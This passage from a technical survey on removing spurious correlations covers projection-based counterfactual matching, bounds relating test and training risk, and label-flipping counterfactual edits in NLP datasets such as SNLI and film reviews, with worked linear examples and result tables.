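Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.5θ₁ = 0, so both weights are zero and the predictor gives every input the same score. Usually, k noisy pairs have k independent differences, even if the true spurious subspace has fewer dimensions. With 100 features, 20 spurious directions and 100 noisy pairs, requiring exactly equal scores within each pair would typically remove all 100 directions.

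A large penalty causes a milder version of the same problem. For these two pairs, λ = 100 nearly eliminates the spurious weight but also reduces the core weight from 0.50 to 0.28, and both weights approach zero as λ grows. Bai and colleagues describe MatchDG's objective as a penalised form of the equality constraint and criticise it for having no way to handle noisy pairs.

Their own method, noisy counterfactual matching, enforces equality only along the main directions in which the pairs differ:

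1. Subtract one member of each pair from the other, and make the k differences the columns of a matrix with d rows.
2. Compute the truncated singular value decomposition of this matrix with rank r. This finds the direction in which the differences have the largest total squared length, then the perpendicular direction with the next largest, and so on up to r directions. These directions form the columns of a matrix Q.
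3. Replace every training input x with Px, where P = I − QQᵀ. This subtracts the part of x that lies along the r directions and leaves the rest unchanged.
4. Train as usual on the projected inputs.

The projection enforces the constraint because θ·(Px) = (Pθ)·x. Whatever weights θ training finds, applying them to the projected inputs is the same as applying Pθ to the original inputs, and Pθ is perpendicular to all r directions. New inputs need the same projection unless Pθ replaces θ as the final weights.

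The decomposition can separate spurious changes from errors if the spurious changes recur across pairs, adding up along a few directions, while the errors vary and spread over many. For the two noisy pairs, the singular values are 5.66 and 0.35, and the main direction is about (0.013, 1). With r = 1, the method removes this direction and leaves weights proportional to 1 and −0.013. The error rate is then 16.5% in the training domain and 15.3% in the test domain, close to the 15.9% from an exact pair. Using only the pair with the error of 0.3 would have given weights proportional to 1 and −0.075 and a training-domain error rate of 19.8%. The second noisy pair helps here because the errors partly cancel, whereas under exact equality it removed the core feature.

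The user has to choose r. Too small a value leaves spurious directions in place, and too large a value removes core ones. The method also assumes that a spurious change moves different inputs in roughly the same directions. This is doubtful for raw pixels, because replacing grass with sand changes each picture differently. In their image experiments, Bai and colleagues instead train a linear classifier on features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, so the directions they remove are in CLIP's feature space.

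## When pairs bound the test risk, and when they make it equal the training risk

Removing the directions in which paired inputs differ limits how much a linear predictor's loss can rise in a new domain. The paper that introduced noisy counterfactual matching proves a bound of this kind, and *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues) extends it to domains where the core features change too. When the pairs are exact and cover the whole spurious subspace, the test risk equals the training risk. Both risks are expected losses over a whole domain, so these results leave out the error from fitting weights to a finite labelled sample.

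### The bound and its proof

For a test example with input x and label y, Bai and colleagues define x′ as the input the same example would have had in the training domain, with the same draw of noise but the training domain's mechanisms. Nobody has to observe x′, because it appears only in the proof.

The difference δ = x − x′ is the pair difference of this imagined pair. Its second moment, M = E[δδᵀ], is a matrix that records how far and in which directions the change of domain moves the inputs. If there are several training domains, M averages over them in proportion to their share of the data. For any weights θ,

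θᵀMθ = E[(θ·δ)²],

which is the average squared change in the score. If both versions of each example have the same label, the theorem gives

log loss: test risk ≤ training risk + √(θᵀMθ)

squared error: test risk ≤ 2 × training risk + 2θᵀMθ.

The proof for log loss has four steps:

1. Write the test input as x′ + δ, so that its score is θ·x′ + θ·δ.
2. The slope of the log loss with respect to the score always lies between −1 and 1. Adding θ·δ to the score therefore changes the loss by at most |θ·δ|.
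3. Average over the test examples. Since x′ has the same distribution as the training inputs and y is its label, the average loss at x′ is the training risk.
4. The average of |θ·δ| is at most the square root of the average of (θ·δ)², which is √(θᵀMθ).

For squared error, the test residual is (y − θ·x′) − θ·δ. Any two numbers a and b satisfy (a − b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², because the right side exceeds the left by (a + b)². Setting a to the training residual, y − θ·x′, and b to θ·δ, then averaging, gives the bound.

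The factor of 2 makes room for the product of a and b, which can be positive or negative. A tighter version follows from the triangle inequality for root-mean-square errors:

√(test risk) ≤ √(training risk) + √(θᵀMθ).

Without any pairs, nothing restricts the direction of θ. If λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of M, then θᵀMθ is at most ‖θ‖²λ₁, and the log-loss bound becomes

test risk ≤ training risk + ‖θ‖√λ₁.

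Bai and colleagues believe this bound is new. They present it for ordinary training, but it holds for weights obtained by any method. The corresponding bound for squared error is twice the training risk plus 2‖θ‖²λ₁.

### How loose the bound is

In the running example, moving from the training domain to the test domain subtracts 4y from the spurious feature, so δ = (0, −4y). The only nonzero entry of M is the spurious feature's diagonal entry, which is 16. With the least-squares weights of 1/6 and 1/3, θᵀMθ is 16/9, or 1.78. The training risk is 1/6, so the bound is 3.9, while the actual test risk is 2.39.

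Using ‖θ‖²λ₁ instead gives a looser bound of 4.8, because it treats the whole weight vector as if it pointed along the spurious feature. The triangle inequality gives 3.0.

The log-loss bound is looser. With logistic weights of 2 and 4, the training log loss is 0.03, and the change of domain lowers the score in favour of the correct label by 16 on every example. The bound is therefore about 16, while the actual test log loss is 6.2. The gap arises because step 2 of the proof allows the loss to rise by as much as the score falls. Here the average score falls from 10 to −6, and the loss hardly rises until the score approaches zero.

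A predictor that always gives a probability of one half has a log loss of 0.69, and one that always outputs zero has a squared error of 1. Bounds of 16 and 3.9 therefore don't rule out that the predictor is worse than these constant ones, and in fact it is wrong 91% of the time. The bounds are informative only if θᵀMθ is small.

### Exact pairs and equal risk

Noisy counterfactual matching does this by projecting out r directions. If the columns of Q are those directions and P = I − QQᵀ, the final weights satisfy θ = Pθ. It follows that

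θᵀMθ = θᵀPMPθ ≤ ‖θ‖²μ,

where μ is the largest eigenvalue of PMP. This number is the largest average squared movement, along any single direction, that remains after the projection. Bai and colleagues state their theorem in this form, with an added term of ‖θ‖√μ for log loss and 2‖θ‖²μ for squared error.

If the removed directions include the whole spurious subspace, μ is zero. Then θ·δ = 0 for every test example, so each one has the same score and label as its training counterpart. The individual and average losses are therefore the same in both domains. Bai and colleagues state this equality for log loss and squared error, but the argument holds for any loss that depends only on the score and the label, including the share of wrong answers.

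Even with μ = 0, the squared-error bound allows the test risk to be up to twice the training risk, so proving that the two are equal requires removing the factor of 2.

The two members of an exact pair differ only within the spurious subspace. The differences from a set of pairs span that subspace when their rank, which measures their diversity, equals its dimension. A 20-dimensional spurious subspace therefore requires 20 pairs with linearly independent differences, regardless of the number of input features or labelled examples.

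### When the pairs miss a direction

Suppose a predictor uses one core feature and two spurious ones, each equal to y plus independent noise of variance 1 in training. In the test domain, both spurious features become −y plus noise. A pair that reverses only one spurious feature removes one direction, and two such pairs, one for each feature, remove both directions. Fitting the remaining weights by least squares gives the following results.

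| Spurious directions removed | Training errors | Test errors | Training squared error | Test squared error | Bound on test squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 72% | 0.25 | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| One | 7.9% | 50% | 0.33 | 1.22 | 1.56 |
| Both | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With one direction removed, the predictor gives equal weight to the core feature and the remaining spurious feature. In the test domain their contributions cancel on average, so the predictor is no more accurate than random guessing.

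The equality result depends on the directions in which the test inputs move, and a single direction can involve several features. In this test domain, both spurious features reverse together, so every δ is a multiple of (0, 1, 1). One pair that reverses both features would therefore make test risk equal training risk here, but it would give no guarantee for a domain in which only one of them reverses.

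UrbanCars is a set of car images with two spurious features, the background and an object that often appears near the car. Bai and colleagues found that using both pairs that changed the background and pairs that changed the object gave higher worst-group accuracy than using either kind alone.

They also varied the number of pairs on coloured handwritten digits, using features from the pretrained network CLIP. With 32 pairs, in-domain accuracy stayed above 75%, the most that digit shape alone allows, so the classifier was still using colour. Test accuracy rose considerably with 128 or 256 pairs. If recolouring moved every image's features in the same few directions, 32 exact pairs should have been plenty. The movement probably differs from image to image, which would increase the number of relevant directions and make the estimates of them noisier.

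### Noise in the pairs

Let D be the matrix whose columns are the exact pair differences, and let ε be the matrix of errors, so that the collected differences are D + ε. Noise turns the estimated directions away from the true ones. One can measure the turn by

dist = ‖Q̃Q̃ᵀ − QQᵀ‖,

where Q contains the leading r directions of D and Q̃ those of D + ε. This distance is the sine of the largest angle between the two subspaces.

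A theorem that Wedin proved in 1972 limits the distance. Write σ₁, σ₂ and so on for the singular values of D in descending order, and ‖ε‖ for the largest singular value of the noise. If

‖ε‖ < (1 − 1/√2)(σ_r − σ_{r+1}),

then dist ≤ 2‖ε‖/(σ_r − σ_{r+1}). The condition requires the gap between the last direction kept and the next one to be at least about 3.4 times the size of the noise. Without such a gap, a small error could swap the two directions.

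The simplest case is the one where r equals the dimension s of the spurious subspace and the exact differences span it. Then σ_{s+1} is zero, μ is at most λ₁ × dist², and the log-loss bound becomes

test risk ≤ training risk + ‖θ‖ × 2√λ₁ ‖ε‖/σ_s.

The bound rises with the noise and the size of the domain shift. It falls as σ_s rises, which happens when the pairs vary more along the spurious direction they cover least.

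Bai and colleagues also state a version for smaller r, which uses the gap σ_r − σ_{r+1} and adds ‖θ‖√λ_{r+1} for the spurious directions that remain. Their proof treats the leading directions of D and M as the same. This is harmless when r = s, because both sets span the whole subspace, but it is an extra assumption for smaller r. Suppose exact pairs change the background a lot and the lighting slightly, so r = 1 removes only the background direction. If the test domain mainly changes the lighting, the largest part of the shift remains, even though λ₂ is small and the stated bound barely exceeds the training risk.

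The noise bound is loose for the two noisy pairs from the previous section, whose differences are (0.3, 4) and (−0.2, 4). Without noise, both differences would be (0, 4), so σ₁ is 5.66 and ‖ε‖ is 0.36, which easily satisfies the gap condition. Wedin's theorem bounds the distance by 0.13, about ten times the actual distance of 0.013.

After logistic regression on the projected inputs, the training log loss is 0.37 and the test log loss is 0.35. Calculating θᵀMθ exactly would give an upper bound of 0.47 on the test loss. The bound from Wedin's theorem is 1.36, which is worse than the loss of 0.69 from always predicting a probability of one half. This bound is loose because it covers the worst possible errors, while the errors in these two pairs partly cancel. Bai and colleagues likewise report that their method still outperformed ordinary training when the gap condition failed.

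Adding more pairs doesn't make the Wedin bound converge to the training risk. If each pair has a typical error of 0.3 in the core feature, then with k pairs ‖ε‖ is about 0.3√k and σ₁ is 4√k, so the upper limit on the distance stays near 0.15 for every k. But if the errors are independent and average zero, more pairs do improve the estimated direction, and its typical tilt falls from about 0.075 with one pair to 0.0075 with 100.

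*GRIT* includes a theorem for this situation. It assumes that the errors in different pairs are independent, average zero and have the same variance v in every direction of the feature space. Such noise adds v to the second moment of the pair differences along every direction, which leaves the order of the directions unchanged. Only random fluctuation turns the estimated subspace, and it shrinks as pairs accumulate. With d features and at least d + log(1/η) pairs, the part of the bound due to noise is, with probability at least 1 − η, at most a constant times

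(√(v/g) + v/g) × √((d + log(1/η))/k).

Here g is the average squared exact difference along the least-covered spurious direction. The constant depends on the sizes of the features, the weights and the test shift. Bai and colleagues also construct cases where the excess risk depends on the noise and on k in the same way, so no general bound can improve on this one by more than a constant factor. For a given total amount of variation, it is better to have pairs whose differences are spread evenly across the spurious directions, because this raises g.

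The assumption that errors average zero is important. If every edit of the background also darkens the animal a little, the error points the same way in each pair, and collecting more pairs makes the estimate converge to the wrong direction.

### What the theorem assumes and what it leaves out

The test risk can equal the training risk while both are high. A predictor with θ = 0 has a log loss of 0.69 in every domain and satisfies every pair constraint, just as a constant function meets the matching condition of Mahajan and colleagues. The theorem of Bai and colleagues doesn't limit the training risk after the projection, and in the running example the projection raises the training error from 1.3% to 15.9%.

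The projection can also remove useful information about the core feature, even when the pairs are exact. Suppose an input has two coordinates, x₁ = y + b + noise and x₂ = b + noise, where b describes the background and both noise terms have variance 1. The label moves the input along (1, 0), and the background moves it along (1, 1), 45° away. An exact pair gives the constraint θ₁ + θ₂ = 0, which leaves the score x₁ − x₂. This score is y plus noise of variance 2, and its sign is wrong 24% of the time. If the background had moved only the second coordinate, the constraint would have left x₁, whose sign would be wrong 15.9% of the time.

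Subtracting x₂ cancels the background but adds the noise in x₂. In the earlier example from Mahajan and colleagues, the spurious direction was also (1, 1), but the second coordinate measured the background without noise, so the subtraction didn't reduce accuracy. The angle alone therefore doesn't determine how much the projection reduces accuracy. If b is zero in both domains, the projection raises the error from 15.9% to 24% and gives no protection.

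Something similar can happen in a network's internal features. *When Can We Trust the Matching Principle?* (2026) reports an experiment with a network that recognises people's activities from motion sensors. The researchers disturbed the signals in ways that preserved the label, such as dropping a sensor channel, and recorded the directions in which the network's 96 features moved. They then penalised a new activity classifier for relying on those directions. Always applying the penalty made the classifier worse in all six settings. The researchers attribute this to overlap between the directions that carry the disturbance and those that carry the activity.

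The theorem's two assumptions are only about the imagined pairs. Each test example must have the same label as its training counterpart, and the two must differ only within the spurious subspace. The running example meets both assumptions, even though its label causes the core feature and Bai and colleagues define core features as causes of the label. If animals also look different in the test domain, or are labeled by different rules there, the first steps of the proof fail.

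*GRIT* relaxes these conditions. The label's distribution given the core part of the input must stay fixed, but the distribution of the core part may change, as when a hospital starts to see more borderline cases. The bound then has an extra term for the resulting change in risk. Pairs that differ only in spurious features can't reduce this term, and even a predictor that ignores the spurious features may have a higher risk in the new domain.

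Under much stronger assumptions, Bai and colleagues prove that the robust predictor, the one with the lowest worst-case risk, gives both members of an exact pair the same prediction. They assume that the set of domains includes some in which nearly every example has whichever spurious value is worst for the predictor. Any dependence on the spurious features can then only raise the worst-case risk.

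The claim can be false with fewer domains. Suppose the running example's spurious feature has mean 2y in one domain and y in the other. Under squared error, the robust linear predictor puts weight 1/3 on each feature, so it gives the two members of a pair different scores. Its worst-case risk is 1/3. The best predictor that gives both members of a pair the same score ignores the spurious feature and has a risk of 1/2 in both domains. The bound and the equality result still hold, but requiring equal scores within pairs raises the worst-case risk.

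### A synthetic test

Bai and colleagues tested their theory on artificial data with 100 dimensions, 20 of them spurious. They drew the 80 core features from a standard Gaussian distribution and set the label to the sign of a random linear combination of them. Each spurious feature had a mean of y/20 and a variance that differed between domains. A random rotation then mixed all 100 features, so each input coordinate combined core and spurious features. They ran the experiment ten times at each of four noise levels for the pairs, labeled 0, 1, 5 and 10.

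Twenty exact pairs were enough to match the accuracy of a model trained directly on the test domain, which is consistent with the rank condition. Accuracy also matched that model's at noise level 1, but was lower at levels 5 and 10.

The experiment needed as many as 20 pairs because its domains differ in the variance of the spurious features. Changing the variance scales each spurious feature's noise by a common factor, so each example moves in its own direction within the 20-dimensional subspace. If the domains had differed only by reversing the spurious means, every example would have moved along a single direction, and one exact pair would have covered it. The experiment therefore tests coverage well, but it doesn't test a reversed correlation like the one in the running example.

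The researchers then fixed the number of pairs at 100 and varied r. At the two lower noise levels, in-domain accuracy fell steadily as r grew, while test accuracy rose to a peak near r = 20 and fell afterwards. At the two higher levels, a slightly larger r worked better. Bai and colleagues explain that with so much noise, the leading directions include some core information and miss some spurious information, so removing a few extra directions eliminates more of the spurious information.

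These data satisfy the theorem's linearity assumption by construction, so the agreement tests the theory and the code, but not whether real edits produce differences that lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

### Choosing how many directions to remove

The example with two spurious features has the same trade-off. As r goes from 0 to 3, with the core direction removed last, accuracy changes as follows.

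| r | In-domain accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.8% | 28% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |

Choosing r by in-domain accuracy selects ordinary training. Removing either a spurious or a core direction lowers this accuracy, so one can't tell from a drop which kind was removed. A rule that tolerates a small loss isn't much better. Allowing a loss of five points would select r = 1 here, which leaves test accuracy at chance.

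In the experiments on images, Bai and colleagues nevertheless selected r by in-domain validation, with good results. On the coloured digits, the selected model had 74.0% accuracy in-domain and 69.3% on the test domain. But they searched only values from 2 to 24. An ordinarily trained classifier on the same features had 85.2% accuracy in-domain and 9.3% on the test domain, so they would have selected it if they had included r = 0 in the search. They therefore relied on prior knowledge that the colour was spurious to decide to remove at least two directions, and used validation only to choose how many more to remove.

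On their version of Waterbirds, in-domain accuracy stayed roughly level for small r and began to fall at about r = 128, while worst-group accuracy rose and then fell. Many values of r therefore have similar in-domain accuracy, even though their worst-group accuracy may differ.

The singular values of the pair differences can help choose r without labels. For the two noisy pairs, they are 5.66 and 0.35, and the large drop after the first suggests r = 1. Wedin's condition supports cutting at such a gap, because the directions before it are those that noise can turn least.

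A gap can be misleading if the pairs rarely change one of the spurious features. Suppose only one pair in 100 changes the lighting, by one unit, while every pair has an error of about 0.3 in a core feature. Over 100 pairs, the squared differences add up to 1 along the lighting direction and about 9 along the core direction, so the decomposition ranks the core direction first. Bai and colleagues give the exact condition for the leading directions to be the spurious ones. The second moment of the pair differences must not mix core and spurious directions, and its smallest value within the spurious subspace must exceed its largest value outside it. If the pairs don't satisfy this condition, no choice of r separates the spurious directions from the core ones, and the remedy is to collect more pairs that change the rarely changed feature.

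Another rule suggested by the theorem is to choose the r with the smallest bound, using held-out pairs to estimate M. In the example with two spurious features, if the held-out pairs move the inputs exactly as the test domain will, the squared-error bounds for r = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 2.50, 1.56, 1.00 and 2.00, so the rule correctly gives r = 2. If the pairs move the inputs only half as far, the first three bounds become 1.00, 0.89 and 1.00, and the smallest bound is at r = 1. As with the penalty of Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, the user has to guess how far the spurious features will move.

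Labelled validation data in which the correlation is weaker, absent or reversed would avoid that guess. When Bai and colleagues used data from the test domain to choose the settings, accuracy on the coloured digits rose from 69.3% to 71.4%, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 81.2% to about 86%. These figures are a best case, because someone who doesn't know the test domain has no such data.

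## Edits that flip the label, and what they miss

To make a label-preserving pair, an editor has to know which changes are irrelevant to the label. A label-flipping edit requires the editor to know what makes the label correct and change only that, so nobody has to name the spurious features. In contrast, *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) combines a language model's predictions on versions of an input that differ only in the shortcut, so the user has to know the shortcut and its possible values.

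### How flipping the label removes a correlation

Let u be any feature that the edit does not change. The original example, with label y, contributes uy to the average that measures the correlation between u and the label. The edited example has the same u but the label −y, so it contributes −uy. If every training example has an edited version, these contributions cancel, and u is uncorrelated with the label in the combined data. The cancellation is exact for any sample size and applies even to features nobody has thought of.

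In the running example, the edit moves the core feature by −2y, so the edited example has a core feature of −y plus noise and a spurious feature of 2y plus noise. These equal y′ plus noise and −2y′ plus noise under the new label y′ = −y, which is the distribution of the test domain. In the combined data, the averages of x₂y and x₁x₂ are both zero. The normal equations become 2θ₁ = 1 and 5θ₂ = 0, so least squares gives the robust weights of ½ and 0.

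Editing only some of the examples leaves part of the correlation in place. With edits for a quarter of them, the test error is 38%, the same as with that many label-preserving copies. A constraint could make up for the missing copies when pairs preserved the label, but it can't make up for missing edits, because the two examples in an edited pair differ in the core feature. The score is supposed to change with that feature, so the difference between the examples gives no equation for the spurious weight.

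The weights also depend on the size of the edit. An edit that moves the core feature by one unit gives weights of 0.38 on the core feature and −0.08 on the spurious one, while a three-unit edit gives 0.45 and 0.09. In both cases the spurious feature is uncorrelated with the label but still correlated with the core feature, so it gets weight as a suppressor. Editors who change as little as possible may therefore overcorrect.

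Joshi and He derive the ideal edit for any number of features, with coefficient vectors μ_r for the core features and μ_s for the spurious ones. An edit adds yz_r to the core features, and they give the best displacement as z_r = −2μ_r. Their printed formula maximises the probability of the flipped label given the edited input, which has no finite maximum because moving further always makes that label more probable. Their answer is correct if the aim is instead to make the edited core features as typical as possible of the opposite class. The average squared distance from that class's mean is ‖2μ_r + z_r‖² plus a constant, so it is smallest when z_r = −2μ_r. Least squares on the combined data then gives the spurious features zero weight and the core features the weights Σ_r⁻¹μ_r, where Σ_r is their covariance matrix, matching the best core-only predictor.

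*Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* interprets label-flipping edits in each of its two causal models. If the text causes the label, the editor sets the causal feature by hand, so it no longer depends on the hidden variable that influences the spurious feature. If the label causes the text, the editor simulates the review the same person would have written with the opposite opinion. Either way, the label no longer depends on the spurious feature, even if the core feature is measured with noise.

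### Core features that nobody edits

The cancellation applies to every feature the editor doesn't change, including core features. Suppose the running example has a second core feature, also equal to y plus noise of variance 1. The table gives the least-squares weights and the error rates in three domains after different edits, with one edited version of every example.

| Core features edited | Weights (core, core, spurious) | Error, training domain | Error, spurious feature unrelated to label | Error, correlation reversed |
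|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14, 0.14, 0.29 | 0.7% | 20.7% | 79.3% |
| Only the first | 0.50, 0, 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| The first in half the examples, the second in the other half | 0.31, 0.31, −0.13 | 20.7% | 8.7% | 2.8% |
| Both in every example | 0.33, 0.33, 0 | 7.9% | 7.9% | 7.9% |

If every edit changes only the first core feature, the predictor stops using the second core feature as well as the spurious one, and its error is twice what it would be if each edit changed both core features. If some edits change the first core feature and others change the second, the predictor keeps using both and gives the spurious feature a small negative weight. This is because the unedited core feature in each edited example still indicates the old label. The spurious feature does too, so subtracting some of it partly offsets the unedited core feature.

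Joshi and He ask when partial edits are worse than no edits at all. Their proposition assumes that all the noise has variance 1 and that μ_r and μ_s both have length 1. In the test domain, the spurious features are pure noise, unrelated to the label. The edits change a subset of the core features with mean vector μ_r1, whose squared length a is the edited share of the core signal. The error of a predictor w is its average squared distance from the scores of the robust predictor w_inv:

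ℓ(w) = E[(w_inv·x − w·x)²].

ℓ measures how far the scores are from the robust ones, not the share of wrong labels. Without edits, ℓ is 1/6. By the proposition, partial edits give a larger ℓ if a is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767.

The proof contains a mistake that changes this threshold. When it multiplies the scores of the two predictors, it treats the edited and unedited core features as uncorrelated, although both follow the label. With the missing term included, the error after partial edits is

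ℓ = (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)),

which exceeds 1/6 only if a is below ½. At a = 0.6, for example, the proposition says that partial edits do harm, but they actually reduce ℓ from 0.167 to 0.125. The share of wrong labels has the same threshold of ½. It is 24.0% without edits and 21.9% with partial edits at a = 0.6. The qualitative claim survives: edits that cover less than half of the core signal are worse than none in this test domain.

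The test domain matters as much as *a*. If the spurious correlation reverses completely, the unedited predictor is wrong half the time, and a predictor trained on any partial edits does better. If the correlation keeps more than about 41% of its training strength, the unedited predictor makes fewer errors than one trained on partial or complete edits.

### Crowd workers' edits of film reviews

In 2019, Kaushik and colleagues published edited versions of 2,440 film reviews, 1,707 of them for training. In pilot tests, crowd workers took about five minutes per revision. The researchers trained several classifiers on the originals and their revisions and, separately, on the same total number of unedited reviews. The table shows the accuracy of a linear support vector machine that used only weighted word counts.

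| Training data | Original film reviews | Revised film reviews | Amazon reviews | Twitter posts | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 unedited reviews | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 61.2% | 81.8% |
| 1,700 reviews and their revisions | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% | 66.5% | 87.6% |

The revisions lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on the original reviews and raised it by 2.4 to 5.8 points in the three new domains. BERT gained 3.6 to 5.1 points in those domains. Of the five kinds of classifier, only one lost accuracy in a new domain, dropping 0.7 points on Amazon reviews.

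The linear classifier's weights suggest why. When trained only on original reviews, it associated "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. Editors had no reason to change these words, so a horror review kept the word "horror" when its label flipped, and the word no longer predicted the label in the combined set of original and revised reviews. A classifier trained only on revised reviews was 91.2% accurate on other revised reviews but 58.3% accurate on originals, as we would expect if the revised set contains the original correlations in reverse.

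Two workers revised each review, and they usually changed different words. Of the positions that either worker changed, both changed only 25.5%, and only 16.2% in the longest reviews. There are evidently many ways to reverse the opinion in a long review, so a large set of edits can cover many core features even if each editor changes only a few.

Kaushik and colleagues also collected edits for natural language inference, using pairs of sentences from the SNLI dataset. The first sentence (the premise) is a photo caption, and the second (the hypothesis) follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. BERT scored 64.6% on pairs with edited premises when trained on a mix of 8,300 original and edited pairs, and 44.6% when trained on 8,300 unedited pairs. On original pairs, it scored lower with the mixed set (73.5%) than with the unedited one (77.8%). Every test set consisted of SNLI pairs or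 revisions from the same project, so these results don't measure accuracy in a new domain.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran that test in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, separately on the same 8,300 original and edited pairs, on five random samples of 8,300 unedited pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone. They measured accuracy on MNLI, whose premises come from ten sources of text. Training on the edited data gave higher accuracy than training on the 1,700 originals, but no higher than training on the same amount of unedited data.

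Huang and colleagues also counted distinct four-word sequences. The edited training set contained 42,500, compared with 60,200 in an unedited set of the same size and 21,500 in the originals alone. An edited sentence repeats most of its original, so it adds fewer new sequences than a fresh example does.

### Training on one kind of edit

Joshi and He tested whether models miss the core features that editors leave alone. They sorted the SNLI edits of Kaushik and colleagues by form, such as replacing a few words with others of the same part of speech, replacing a short phrase, only inserting words, or changing a number. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single kind and, for comparison, on 1,400 unedited pairs. Each column of the table is a test set with one kind of edit and the matching originals.

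| Training data | Replaced words | Insertions | Replaced phrases | Quantifiers | Negation | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

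Models trained on word replacements or insertions did best on their own kind of edit and often did worse on other kinds than the baseline trained on unedited data. The model trained on phrase replacements did well on several kinds, which may be because phrase replacement is a broad category that overlaps with the others.

These figures come from a single sample of the data. In an appendix that averages over five samples, the models trained on replaced words and replaced phrases beat the unedited baseline on all six test sets. The model trained on insertions stayed below the baseline on four of the six, most clearly on negation (57.8% against 66.8%). Each model still did better than the others on its own kind of edit. The evidence that the benefit of training on one kind of edit doesn't fully carry over to other kinds is therefore stronger than the evidence that such training does harm.

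Making edits a smaller share of the training data also reduced the harm. When 10% of 7,000 training examples were edits of one kind, accuracy on a test set with all kinds of edit was between 72.9% and 73.4%, compared with 71.4% after training on unedited data alone. This fits the linear model, in which the unedited core features lose all their weight only if every example has an edited version.

To test whether more varied edits help, Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added one kind of edit at a time, starting with insertions. Accuracy on MNLI rose with the number of kinds, and with all of them it beat the unedited baseline. The amount of data stayed the same, so the gain came from the mix of edits. However, they added the kinds in only one order, so some may have been more useful than others.

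Collecting more edits of the usual sort didn't have the same effect. Edited data gave better MNLI accuracy than unedited data only below about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, accuracy with edited data levelled off, and unedited data gave better results. With yes/no questions about a text passage, adding more edited data lowered performance on a different question-answering dataset. Joshi and He suspect that the model overfitted to the few kinds of edits workers tended to make.

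Edited data was less useful for a better pretrained model. On MNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with edited SNLI data and 59.7% with unedited data, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with unedited data. The edits were meant to teach models the core features, which Joshi and He suggest RoBERTa can already learn from unedited examples. These scores are from 2021, and both models are now old.

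### When the edits strengthen a spurious cue

Edits can also strengthen a spurious correlation. In SNLI, as in MNLI, negation words correlate with the contradiction label. Joshi and He found that adding the edited pairs raised the share of contradictions among hypotheses with such words. They tested models on MNLI pairs with the phrase "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the label. Accuracy was 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on the same amount of unedited data. On naturally occurring MNLI pairs that contain a negation but no contradiction, it was 55.7% and 63.3%, respectively. Huang and colleagues had found the same weakness with the added phrase, and in their test models trained on the edited data did worse even than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone.

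The cancellation fails here because the editor changes the spurious feature along with the label. In the running example, suppose each edit also moves the spurious feature x₂ by −ty. The average of x₂y in the combined data is then t/2. It is zero if the editor leaves x₂ alone, returns to its original value of 2 at t = 4, and keeps growing after that. An editor who inserts "not" to turn entailments into contradictions moves the negation cue in this way.

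Word overlap between the premise and hypothesis causes a similar problem. Among pairs where more than 90% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise, the edits raised the share of entailments. Models trained on either the edited or the unedited data had accuracy below 10% on test pairs with this overlap but no entailment, so the edits gave no visible protection against this cue.

### Why the results can all hold

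The gains on film reviews and the null result on inference both come from comparing edited data with an equal amount of unedited data, so training set size doesn't explain why the results differ. The linear model suggests two other explanations.

The first is coverage, meaning how many of the core features an edit changes. Film reviews usually contain opinions in many places, and editors often changed several of them. In an inference pair, however, changing one word is often enough to flip the label, so each edit may change only one core feature and leave the others looking irrelevant. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) criticise minimal edits on similar grounds. They used a language model to write counterfactual film reviews with larger changes and more varied language, and in some settings these improved sentiment classifiers more than human edits did.

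The other explanation is the test domain. Words like "horror" are little help in predicting whether a review of a kitchen appliance or a restaurant is positive, so a classifier loses little accuracy in those domains by ignoring them. MNLI, by contrast, was made in a similar way to SNLI and has the same correlation between negation and contradiction. When a spurious correlation persists at test time, removing it from the training data doesn't improve average accuracy and can reduce it. None of these papers tests this explanation, but it would explain why edits improve results on Yelp and have no effect on MNLI.

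Joshi and He cite research on question answering which found that edits help only when they are much cheaper to write than new examples. They also cite other research which found that the two cost about the same.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Language models can now write the edits, which makes large sets of edited examples affordable. *SALAD* (2025) uses a language model to flip a sentence's label by changing a few words, then trains a classifier to keep the two versions apart in its internal representation. *iFlip* (2026) revises each edit repeatedly until the label flips, trains classifiers on the edited examples, and tests those classifiers on human-written counterfactuals.

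Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, avoids the negation problem by editing only the premise. The method first searches SNLI hypotheses for two-word phrases that predict the label, such as "nobody is", which always appeared with the contradiction label. The language model gpt-5-mini then rewrites the premise so that the unchanged hypothesis gets a different label. Each phrase now occurs equally often with its usual label and with another one, so it no longer predicts the label on its own. Two language models check the edits, and the pipeline discards any that either model rejects.

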